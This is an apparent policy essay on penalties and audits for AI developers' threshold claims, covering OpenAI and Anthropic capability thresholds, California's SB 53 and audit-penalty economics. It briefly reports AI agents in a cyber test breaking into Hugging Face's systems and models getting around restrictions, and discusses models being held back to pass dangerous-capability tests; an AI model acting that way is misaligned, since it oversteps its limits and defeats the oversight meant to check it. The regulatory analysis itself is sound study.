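# Penalties for misleading statements and audit-backed self-reporting in AI safety regulation

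## What developers claim about thresholds and why regulators cannot easily check it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They then tell governments and the public what they found, but mostly only the companies have the evidence. Audit-backed self-reporting is a form of regulation that still relies on developers' own reports but is meant to keep them honest. It requires developers to report, has an auditor check some of the reports, and penalizes developers that mislead their readers. Income tax works in much the same way. Taxpayers declare their own income, the tax office examines a small share of the returns, and the fear of a fine influences many more people than the office examines.

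Here, a self-report is any information that a developer publishes, or gives to a regulator, about its own models or conduct. In an audit, the state or an independent body checks a self-report against evidence.

### Capability thresholds

The self-reports that matter most concern capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer describes in advance, together with what it will do if a model gets there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical" in cybersecurity:

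- The model can find flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working zero-day exploits of every severity, without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the defenders do not yet know about.)
- The model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. A model meets CB-2 if it could substitute for the few people with the rare expertise and judgement needed to make new ones.

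No single test settles whether a model meets any of these definitions. The developer has to judge what counts as "many", "hardened" or "significantly". The developer also wrote the definition and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold loses time and customers. OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections. It then limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow, and warned ordinary users that the new safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. Anthropic gives models with CB-1 abilities filters that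 try to detect and block weapons requests as they arrive. Its most capable general-release models also have broader safeguards that restrict some dual-use biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that laboratories whose work suffers can apply to a verification programme.

### Two claims from September 2026

A threshold claim is a developer's statement about whether a model has reached a defined level of dangerous capability. Two claims made three weeks apart show how much these statements can differ.

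Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. In the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its argument against CB-2 rests largely on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already placed below that threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model there. According to the Transparency Hub, these weaknesses were struggling to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresenting the scientific literature by relying on the abstracts of papers, and making scientific errors that users without expertise in the field failed to notice.

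OpenAI made the opposite claim, and took longer to reach it. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it declared that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and it repeated the finding in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model two days later.

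Part of the evidence for the designation came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra clearly beat its predecessor there too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox (the walled-off area in which a browser runs web content) and executed commands on the host computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user full control.

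Regulators have more reason to fear that a developer will falsely place its model below a threshold than that it will falsely call the model Critical. Placing a model below a threshold usually spares the developer some burdens, while calling it Critical adds them, although that label may also advertise the model's strength. Opus 5.5 fits this pattern less well, since Anthropic gave it the expanded biology safeguards anyway. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged well below Opus 5.5 in this area, with the narrower set.

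### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Several of the researchers had inside knowledge of the subject because they worked at Google DeepMind, itself a developer. The paper lists what a developer could tell a government: the results of internal and external safety tests, current and planned training runs, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents (including near misses that did no harm), and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or it did not adopt them. The 2026 claims illustrate the information deficit in practice.

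Developers base these claims partly on test results. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated AI research, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach 85%. An outsider cannot tell whether the problems were representative, how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model, or why Anthropic set the bar at 85% rather than 60%.

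Tests that a developer did not run are even harder to notice. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, Anthropic assessed CB-1 abilities with automated tests only, without the human experts and participants it uses for its strongest models, reasoning that Haiku is not at the frontier. That may well be sensible, and Anthropic disclosed it. If it had not, readers would have seen four test scores and no sign that anything was missing. Claims about one model can also depend on claims about another. Anthropic placed Haiku 5.5 below CB-2 mainly because it is weaker than models already placed below CB-2, including Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had judged partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1. A mistake about Mythos 5.1 could therefore carry over to several later models, and to find it while checking a claim about one of them, an auditor would have to go back to the evidence on Mythos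 5.1.

Claims about unreleased models are also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it decided one night in August that the model might be Critical, and outsiders learned of this the next day because OpenAI chose to publish it. Internal incidents are similarly hard to see from outside. OpenAI has acknowledged that AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As an outside victim, Hugging Face could notice the break-in and complain, but when a model gets around its restrictions without leaving the developer's own network, only people who work for the developer can witness it.

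Outside testers fill some of these gaps, though fewer than a quick reading of a system card might suggest. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) names two that examined the model before release, Frontier Design and METR, and the system card describes external testing as consistent with its finding on AI research. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that it had ten business days of access to the model for its capability tests, under an unpaid agreement. It looked only at AI research and development, and did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This is useful evidence from a competent outsider, but it is not an audit of the threshold claim, and it has no bearing on CB-2.

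Making developers publish everything would expose trade secrets about training methods, and the details of a good weapons test would help people who intend harm. A regulator could receive the material in confidence, but it would then need staff able to understand it. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs secure storage, technical competence, legal authority and independence to do this job, and they describe the combination as a new capacity that governments have yet to build.

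### Lying, misleading and not knowing

A developer's claim about a threshold can be wrong for three different reasons, and a law that treats them alike will handle at least one badly.

The developer may lie. Its own tests put the model above the threshold and it announces that the model is below.

A developer's statement may mislead by what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. One easy way to do this is through the choice of which version of a model to test. OpenAI noted that its internal benchmark results for Astra came from the version with special access for security work, not the one ordinary users get. Anthropic likewise ran its threshold tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it adds in its products. These are the right choices for measuring what the model can do. A developer that wanted a low score could instead test the restricted product, report the number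 accurately, and not mention that the product was restricted. Lawyers would call that omitted fact material, meaning important enough to affect the judgement of the person the statement is addressed to.

A developer may also not know whether its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI admitted this kind of uncertainty in its announcement of 7 August. Anthropic made a broader admission about Mythos 5.1, writing that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. It assumed the worse case and applied the safeguards. A less cautious company with the same doubts could have concluded that its model was below the threshold, and sincerely believed it.

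A lying company differs from an honestly mistaken one in its state of mind. In US securities fraud law, the guilty state of mind, meaning intent or recklessness, is called scienter. The distinction matters because a fine can deter lying, and selective disclosure too if the law covers omissions, but it cannot give a developer knowledge that nobody has. Fining honest mistakes may even do harm, because a developer can avoid being wrong by saying less or by not running the test. A safe harbour, a rule that shields defined statements or disclosures from liability, is one way to limit that harm. The hard cases fall between ignorance and deceit, where a company could have found out the truth but preferred not to.

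### A duty to report, an audit and a penalty

The remedy combines a duty to disclose, audits and penalties because each is weak alone. A penalty for false statements does nothing about a developer that makes none, so the law must first require developers to make statements. Someone must then check those statements against the evidence, because a false one otherwise looks the same as a true one. Finding a false statement changes little if the developer only has to correct it. How often to audit depends partly on how large the fines are, and vice versa, since a developer considering a lie will weigh both the chance of being caught and the size of the fine.

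Audit-backed reporting requires the regulator to decide only whether a developer's statements are true, whereas a licensing system requires it to decide whether a model is safe enough before the developer may train or release it. Checking the statements is easier, and an agency with few AI specialists is more likely to get it right. But a reporting rule doesn't stop a developer from truthfully disclosing that its model is extremely dangerous and releasing it the same day. Preventing that release would take another rule or public alarm.

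Under liability for harm, a court orders a company to pay after its product has injured someone, and the injured party has to show that the product was the cause. That is late for the disasters these thresholds concern. A penalty for a false report doesn't require a victim, because the developer commits the offence by making the statement, which may be years before anyone misuses the model, and even if no one ever does.

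The main working example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026, and the state's Attorney General enforces it with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law regulates two classes of company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

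Large developers carry most of the duties. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* gives the statutory definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Each developer, not the state, sets the capability thresholds in its framework and describes how it tests for them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk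 from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances. California therefore requires developers to report and lets the Attorney General fine them for false threshold claims, but it does not require independent audits to check those claims. SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have required such audits every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

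## How audits and penalties can make truthful reporting the better choice

A developer that finds its model above a threshold can report this and accept the resulting delays and safeguards, or it can claim the model is below the threshold and hope nobody checks. Economists have studied similar choices since the late 1960s, mostly those of criminals, polluters and taxpayers, and the core of their answer can be shown in a few lines of algebra.

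### The truthful reporting condition

Let G be what a developer gains by claiming to be below the threshold, such as extra weeks of sales and not having to build some safeguards. An auditor examines the claim with probability p. The audit detects a false claim with probability d and wrongly judges a true claim to be false with probability e. The developer pays a penalty F when an audit finds that it lied.

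Start with a developer whose model is above the threshold. Honesty brings it no extra gain, so count that outcome as zero. A lie brings G, but it costs F whenever an auditor both looks and finds the truth, which makes the average cost p·d·F. Honesty is at least as good as lying when

p·d·F ≥ G

This is the truthful reporting condition: the developer must expect to lose at least as much by lying as it gains.

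Audits also threaten developers that have nothing to hide. A developer whose model really is below the threshold gets G by saying so, and runs a risk of a mistaken finding that costs it p·e·F on average. If that cost is larger than G, the developer does better to call its harmless model dangerous. It tells the truth only when p·e·F ≤ G. Putting the two conditions together gives the penalty a floor and a ceiling:

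G/(p·d) ≤ F ≤ G/(p·e)

Suppose a developer gains $200 million by making a safety claim, whether or not it is true. An auditor examines one claim in four, catching 80% of the false claims it examines and wrongly rejecting 5% of the true ones. A false claim then has a 20% chance of being penalized, and a true one has a 1.25% chance. The penalty must exceed $1 billion ($200 million divided by 0.2) to deter false claims, but stay below $16 billion ($200 million divided by 0.0125) so that developers still gain from making true ones. Honest developers prefer a penalty near the lower end of this range, because mistaken findings cost them an average of $12.5 million when the penalty is $1 billion and the whole $200 million when it is $16 billion.

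Dividing the ceiling by the floor gives d/e. Both G and p drop out, so auditing more often lowers the two limits together and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Only more accurate audits widen the range. With the same gain and the same audit rate, it shrinks like this:

| Chance of catching a false claim (d) | Chance of condemning a true one (e) | Lowest penalty that works | Highest penalty that works |
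|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | $1 billion | $16 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $1.6 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | $2.7 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 0 | 0.05 | none | none |

In the fifth row, liars and honest developers fail the audit equally often, so the result doesn't help tell them apart, and the only penalty left makes developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the last row, d is zero, so p·d·F is zero however large F is, and no finite penalty works. Real audits can come close to this. If a developer tests a deliberately restricted version of its model and leaves that out of its report, an auditor who only reads the report has almost no chance of noticing.

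In the algebra, a developer keeps its gain even when an audit catches it. Tax offices, by contrast, collect the unpaid tax as well as a fine. If a court could also take back the $200 million, the minimum fine would fall from $1 billion to $800 million. But much of what a developer gains from a false claim is a head start over its competitors, and it is hard to see how a court would take that back.

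### Trading audits for penalties

The floor depends on the product of p and F. A state could therefore audit 2.5% of claims instead of 25%, raise the minimum penalty from $1 billion to $10 billion, and deter lying just as well. Gary Becker made this argument about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Kaplow and Shavell (1994) restate it in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, arguing that any fine below the largest feasible one is wasteful because the state could raise the fine, check fewer people and get the same behaviour. In *Audits as Signals*, Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) parody the conclusion as a proposal that the state execute somebody for double parking once a decade.

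Becker's trade leaves honest developers' expected loss from mistaken penalties at $12.5 million, because the chance of one falls from 1 in 80 to 1 in 800 while the penalty grows tenfold, to $10 billion. But Becker's argument holds only if a company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average loss. A company that fears being destroyed by such a fine might refuse to make even a true claim.

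Kotowski and colleagues mention a second objection, that one inspection often uncovers offences of very different seriousness. A highway patrol officer sees both reckless drivers and drivers without seat belts. Likewise, an auditor going through a developer's test records would find both false threshold claims and clerical errors. The audit rate is the same for both, so the penalties have to differ, and most must be well below the maximum.

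Raising a fine above what the company can pay also adds no deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell cap the sanction and suggest interpreting the cap as the offender's wealth. For a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, a $200 million gain is about five months of revenue, and the $1 billion minimum penalty is two years of revenue. If the company could pay at most $400 million, auditors who catch 80% of false claims would have to examine almost two claims in three. If it could pay $250 million, they would have to examine every claim, and below that no amount of auditing would be enough. A law can create the same problem by setting its maximum penalty too low. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, a single false claim worth $200 million would be profitable even if the state were certain to discover it.

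The threat of prison can deter people who can't afford to pay a fine. Kaplow and Shavell point out that under self-reporting this threat costs society nothing, because all guilty people confess and nobody goes to jail. Their argument is weaker when audits are sometimes wrong, because some people who told the truth would then go to jail.

### The price of confessing

In a 1991 working paper, Kaplow and Shavell modelled what changes when the law lets offenders report themselves. Kotowski and colleagues illustrate this with a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of detection. An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay $100, so if the law charges $99 for a confession, the offender does better to confess. The offence still costs about as much as before, so people are no keener to commit it, but inspectors no longer need to check those who confess. If 20 of 100 firms have broken a rule and inspectors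 check 10% of the firms that haven't confessed, they make ten inspections when nobody reports and eight when all the offenders do. Confessing also replaces the risk of a large fine with a known payment, which cautious people will value.

When audits miss some offenders, the developer's loss from the delays and safeguards that follow an honest admission must be no more than p·d·F. In the running example, with the penalty at its $1 billion minimum, p·d·F is $200 million, which equals G. A state can therefore encourage honesty by reducing that loss, as well as by auditing more or raising fines. If officials reviewed safeguards faster and so cut the loss to $100 million, the minimum penalty would fall to $500 million. This approach has a limit, because the purpose of reporting that a model has reached the threshold is to get safeguards applied. Waiving them to reward honesty would leave the models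 unprotected, even though the reports were accurate.

In Kaplow and Shavell's main model, people report something they did. In a threshold claim, a developer reports what a model can do, which the developer may not have intended. Kaplow and Shavell also cover a closer case, in which a firm takes precautions against a spill and then reports the spill if it happens anyway. There too, the firm reports if it would pay no more for reporting than the expected penalty for silence. That rule, at least, carries over to threshold claims.

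Other parts of Kaplow and Shavell's model fit AI regulation less well. In their model, the penalty for confessing is also meant to discourage the harmful act. An AI regulator may not want to discourage developers from building capable models that they protect properly, so it can set what it imposes on developers who report to encourage honesty and safety, and worry less about deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that a firm knows whether it has spilled anything, whereas a developer may not know whether its AI model is above the threshold.

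Kaplow and Shavell point out that if audits are sometimes wrong but the incentives work perfectly, all the guilty confess, so everyone the state punishes for a false report is innocent. The first developer fined under a well-designed law could be one that told the truth but whose report an audit wrongly found to be false. That is a good reason to let developers contest findings, and to spend money on lowering e even when nobody seems to be lying.

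Kaplow and Shavell also work out which reports should be audited most often when there are several levels of harm. Suppose it costs a developer nothing to say that its model is below both of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, $50 million to admit that it is at CB-1, and $200 million to admit that it is at CB-2. Suppose also that audits are perfect and that the state can take at most $1 billion from the developer in total. Their formula then gives an audit rate of 20% for claims to be below both thresholds, about 16% for claims of CB-1, and zero for admissions of CB-2. The rate is lower for CB-1 claims because a developer that hides a CB-2 model behind one saves only $150 million, so slightly fewer audits are enough to deter it.

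Older work on auditing describes the same pattern. Robert Townsend's 1979 article studied costly state verification, in which one party to a contract knows the outcome and the other must pay to learn it. Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) and Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) analysed random audits. Kaplow and Shavell report that this literature generally finds that the best schemes punish lying as heavily as possible, do not punish the truth, and audit most often the reports that cost the reporter least.

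Several of these models also allow the state to reward people whom an audit finds truthful. Border and Sobel cap the reward, while Mookherjee and Png assume that people dislike risk, which keeps the best reward finite. Arun Malik (1993) studied self-reporting independently of Kaplow and Shavell, using a model of pollution that varies by chance. His model also allows for imperfect audits, which makes it one of the models closer to the threshold problem.

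### Whether the regulator will keep auditing, and how well

This assumes that the regulator announces an audit rate and keeps to it, which is difficult. If developers believe the announcement, they report truthfully, and the audits cost money but find nothing. The regulator is then tempted to stop auditing, and once developers expect it to stop, they have a reason to lie again. Kotowski and colleagues think this problem goes away for an agency that expects to exist for a long time, because people base their expectations of future audits on its current ones. Their argument is convincing for a tax office, but a new AI office with a few developers to watch and a budget to defend every year has less of a reputation to protect. A legislature could help it by writing the audit rate into law. SB 53 does not require audits, so in California p is the probability that a developer assigns to an investigation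 or a leak.

Developers may also not know how good the audits are, which is the main subject of *Audits as Signals*. Kotowski and colleagues imagine a strong agency that discovers the truth whenever it audits and a weak one that never does. People filing reports cannot be sure which they face. In the running example, if developers thought there was a 20% chance the auditors were useless, the floor would rise from $1 billion to $1.25 billion.

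The same uncertainty lets a weak agency bluff. If it copies the routines of a strong one, it may receive truthful reports that it could not have checked. Kotowski and colleagues suggest this approach for bank regulation, where banks can pay people far more to disguise risks than the state can pay people to find them. AI regulators face a similar imbalance. But the bluff works only while nobody knows how weak the auditors are, and it could end if a single false claim passed an audit and later became public.

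More surprisingly, their model shows that higher penalties can lead to more lying. In their tax example, one person in five is a high earner who owes 11, the rest owe 5, and each audit costs 2.5. If a strong agency audits half of the low returns, a penalty of 6 on top of the unpaid tax is enough to keep high earners honest. Above 6.5, however, the strong agency can earn more by auditing less, letting some people cheat and collecting penalties from those it catches. Weak agencies then imitate it part of the time, taxpayers can no longer tell which kind of agency they face, and some high earners start to cheat.

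This result assumes that the agency in the example wants to maximize its revenue, including penalties. Kotowski and colleagues defend this as a fair description of many agencies, where officials win promotion by producing fines and convictions. Regulators can avoid this incentive by sending fines to the general budget and holding officials accountable for how many developers comply. The agency would then have no reason to allow false reports so that it could collect fines for them.

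*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about penalties. In its model, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the auditor. The two papers' models differ in what people know about the audits. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false report and that everyone knows this, so nobody has to guess how capable the auditor is. A state that can publicly demonstrate that its audits work has less reason to fear the perverse effect of high penalties.

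Das and colleagues are also more pessimistic than Kaplow and Shavell about what people do when they are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, as the developer in the running example is at a penalty of exactly $1 billion. Kaplow and Shavell follow the usual convention and assume that they tell the truth, while Das and colleagues assume that they do whatever is worst for the auditor. A prudent regulator should make the more pessimistic assumption and set the penalty somewhat above the floor, especially since its estimates of p and d will be rough.

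Their main contribution is a fast method for calculating how often to audit each kind of report. They also find that an auditor gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting its audit rates. This finding assumes, among other things, that so many people are reporting that no single report changes the overall pattern. That is reasonable for benefit claims, the case they have in mind, but there are only a few frontier developers, and each could change the pattern by itself.

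Uncertainty about audits also makes it hard to judge the auditors. A regulator that has never found a false claim may have deterred them all or may be unable to recognize one. Kotowski and colleagues show that any success rate, including zero, is compatible with both a good audit strategy and an incompetent agency. If a legislature judged its AI office by the number of lies it uncovered, it would not learn whether the office was competent, and it would give the office a reason to let some lies happen.

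### Letting developers choose their own rules

The schemes discussed so far apply the same audit rate and penalty to every developer. A regulator could instead offer developers a choice of rules and learn from what each one picks. In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposes two tracks to deal with the regulator's lack of information. On the first, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor and in return faces lighter rules. On the second, it keeps its secrets but accepts strict liability, meaning it pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

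An example with invented numbers shows how the tracks could separate careful developers from careless ones. A careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and a careless one has a 10% chance. On the liability track, the careful developer therefore expects to pay $10 million and the careless one $100 million. The transparent track costs $2 million in paperwork and always includes an audit, which a careless developer fails 80% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. If the fine for failing is $140 million, the careful developer expects to pay $9 million on the transparent track and chooses it. The careless developer would expect to pay $114 million there, so it chooses liability, which reveals that it is careless. Any fine between $122.5 million and $160 million would produce the same choices.

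The separation can fail when developers cannot pay in full for the accidents they cause. Suppose that neither company could pay more than $500 million before going bankrupt. Average liability then falls to $5 million for the careful developer and $50 million for the careless one. The careful developer will join the transparent track only if the fine is below $60 million, and the careless one will stay away only if the fine is above $60 million, so no fine separates them. Many developers could not pay for a catastrophe of the size SB 53 covers, so Fryer's second track would need compulsory insurance or some other guarantee of payment for its price to have much effect.

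*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) turns the menu into a kind of bet. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence whose value depends on how the developer's model performs on the regulator's tests. In one experiment, the fee is 15 and the largest possible payout is 250. Suppose a licence pays 250 if the model passes and nothing if it fails. If a model that breaks the rules passes at most 6% of the time, its owner has an expected payout of at most 15, which is no more than the fee. The owner of a sound model that passes 80% of the time has an expected payout of 200. The regulator does not need to know which developers have bad models, because those developers have no reason to pay the fee.

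A test of the idea used image classifiers that had to tell waterbirds from land birds. One classifier relied heavily on the background, so it tended to mistake a waterbird photographed on land for a land bird. The payout from its licence never covered the fee. A second classifier, trained to depend less on the background, earned the maximum payout.

The paper also proves when such a menu can exist. Roughly, any blend of two forbidden models must also be forbidden. Otherwise, a developer could switch at random between two forbidden models and produce test results that look acceptable.

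OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability could have this problem, because a model meets it by satisfying either of two conditions. If a regulator tested each condition separately and drew the line at a 50% success rate, a model that scored 80% on the first test and 10% on the second would be over the line, and so would a model with the reverse scores. But a developer that alternated between the two models would score 45% on each test, which is below the line. The value of a licence to this developer is the average of its values to the owners of the two models, so any licence that attracted this developer would also attract at least one of those owners.

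A larger obstacle is that a developer can easily make a model look less capable than it is. The model in the bird experiment passed by recognizing birds well, which is hard to fake. But a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities by doing badly, so a developer that secretly held its model back could buy the licence, confident that the model would pass. The regulator would still need audits to make sure that it was testing the model at full strength.

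Insurers face a related kind of dishonesty when a company insures one model and runs another. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a menu of contracts for different models, with penalties set so that a company never does better by naming the wrong one. Chen also shows how a contract can accidentally reward failure. In one set of trials, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 produced unusable instructions about 36% of the time. A contract that counted those cases as safe because the model had done nothing harmful would favour unreliable models. An audit has the same weakness if the auditor counts a test with no usable result as a pass.

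### When nobody is sure of the gain or the truth

A regulator will rarely know G, which depends on a company's customers, how far ahead its rivals are and how expensive the safeguards turn out to be. The company also has good reason to understate it. But the regulator doesn't need an exact figure, because the range between the floor and the ceiling is wide. With the audit rate and accuracy of the running example, a penalty of $4 billion makes truthful reporting the better choice for both kinds of developer whenever G is between $50 million and $800 million. With the less accurate audits in the third row of the table, the same penalty works only when G is between $200 million and $500 million. More accurate audits therefore also let a regulator rely on a rougher estimate of G.

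Penalties would deter lying better if they grew with the gain from it. Das and colleagues mention that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover. A penalty of ten times a developer's gain would deter lying whenever the state had at least a 10% chance of catching the lie, however large the gain. The state would still have to estimate the gain, but it could do so afterwards, once it could see the sales.

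Doubt about the truth itself is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer thinks there is some probability, q, that its model is above the threshold, and the law punishes a wrong claim whatever the developer believed. If the developer claims to be below, an audit condemns it with probability q·d + (1 − q)·e. The developer makes the claim as long as

p·F·[q·d + (1 − q)·e] ≤ G

At a penalty of $1 billion, even a developer that is 90% sure its model is above the threshold will claim to be below it, because it expects to lose about $181 million and gain $200 million. This minimum penalty deters a developer that knows its claim is false but does little to deter one that only suspects it. At $2 billion, developers stop making the claim when they see more than about a 47% chance that their model is above the threshold. That cutoff falls to 20% at $4 billion and about 7% at $8 billion.

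The size of the penalty therefore also determines how much doubt a developer can have and still tell the public that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic treats models as CB-1 when it cannot be confident either way, which is the kind of caution a high penalty would produce. For a threshold that concerns mass casualties, 7% doubt seems a more sensible limit than 47%. But a high penalty of this kind also punishes the honest mistakes that SB 53's good-faith exception is meant to spare.

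A yes-or-no claim is a crude way to report something uncertain. When Singh and colleagues allow developers to be unsure about their own models, the developers choose licences whose value rises gradually with the evidence over ones that pay everything or nothing. Developers could likewise report the probability that their model is above a threshold, and the penalty could depend on how far off they were. If the penalty is set by a formula called a proper scoring rule, developers get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

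deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, studies a penalty based on such a rule. In his model, a company declares how its AI system will be used, and the auditor tests the system on that mix of uses. The company can make the system look safer by declaring too many easy uses, so the regulator compares the declaration with the actual traffic and charges for the difference.

deVadoss proves that, under fairly general conditions, no finite penalty of this kind produces complete honesty. If 30% of the real use is risky and the company declares 20%, the rule adds 0.02 to its penalty score. If it declares 25%, the rule adds only 0.005. Halving the lie cuts the penalty to a quarter but cuts the benefit only to about half, so the benefit of a small enough lie always exceeds the penalty. A larger penalty makes the remaining lie smaller. Under the weakest assumptions, the regulator has to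 quadruple the penalty to halve his upper limit on the gap between the declared and the real mix. He tested his mechanisms only on synthetic data, so how companies would respond is still unknown.

His proposal also needs an outcome to score the company against. A regulator can use a company's logs to check how people used its system last month, but not whether a model could have helped someone build a weapon if nobody tried. For a threshold claim, the regulator would have to score the developer's probability against an audit's finding. A developer that understood this would report its estimate of what the auditor would find.

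## Defining a false or misleading safety statement: California's SB 53 and similar laws

The calculations so far take for granted that a threshold claim is either true or false. A statute has to say which claims it covers and what makes one of them false. SB 53 does so with two prohibitions and an exception. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws:

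- A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk.
- A large frontier developer may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented, or complied with, its frontier AI framework.
- Neither prohibition applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

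### Whose statements, and about what

Both prohibitions apply only to developers. If an outside tester such as METR published a false account of a model, SB 53 would not cover the tester. The July 2025 draft, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting or omitting material facts. Legislators dropped that rule along with the audits.

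SB 53 does not limit the form or audience of a statement, so it could be a system card, a blog post, a remark to a journalist or a letter to the state. OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra would count as a statement, although SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish it.

The limits on subject matter are tighter, because catastrophic risk covers less than danger in general. For instance, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a false claim that a model is useless to skilled human hackers could fall outside the first prohibition. OpenAI's definition of Critical fits the statute well, because it describes a model that needs either no human intervention or only a general goal. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a poor fit, because the statute's list of incidents does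 not include fast research.

The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer accused of hiding that its model can provide information about weapons could answer that the information was already in published papers. That defence would be harder to make for a threshold like CB-1, which concerns how much a model helps a person as well as what information it can provide.

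The second prohibition depends on what the developer has written in its own framework. In Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, described the bill as requiring developers to define their own safety protocols, publish them and then follow them. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, so a developer that skips a test its framework promises and then announces that it ran every test has committed two violations.

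If a developer commits only to "appropriate testing" in its framework, a court has almost nothing to compare with what the developer did. The July draft of SB 53 required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", but the enacted law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

### "Materially", "false" and "misleading"

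SB 53 does not define "materially", but on the word's usual meaning even a tiny error can qualify. Suppose a developer reports a test score of 61% when its records show 62%. The error would normally be unimportant, but if the developer's framework sets the threshold at 62%, it hides the fact that the model has reached the threshold. Courts will probably borrow from securities law, where they have interpreted the word for decades.

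SB 53 forbids misleading statements as well as false ones. A developer that accurately reports a restricted product's score but omits the restriction therefore can't defend itself just by showing that each sentence was correct.

The prohibitions apply to statements, so a developer does not violate them by saying nothing about a subject. Its silence may break another rule, though, because a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

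### The good-faith exception

The prohibitions do not mention knowledge or intent, so on their own they would cover honest mistakes. The exception exempts some of these mistakes, but only if the developer meets both of its conditions.

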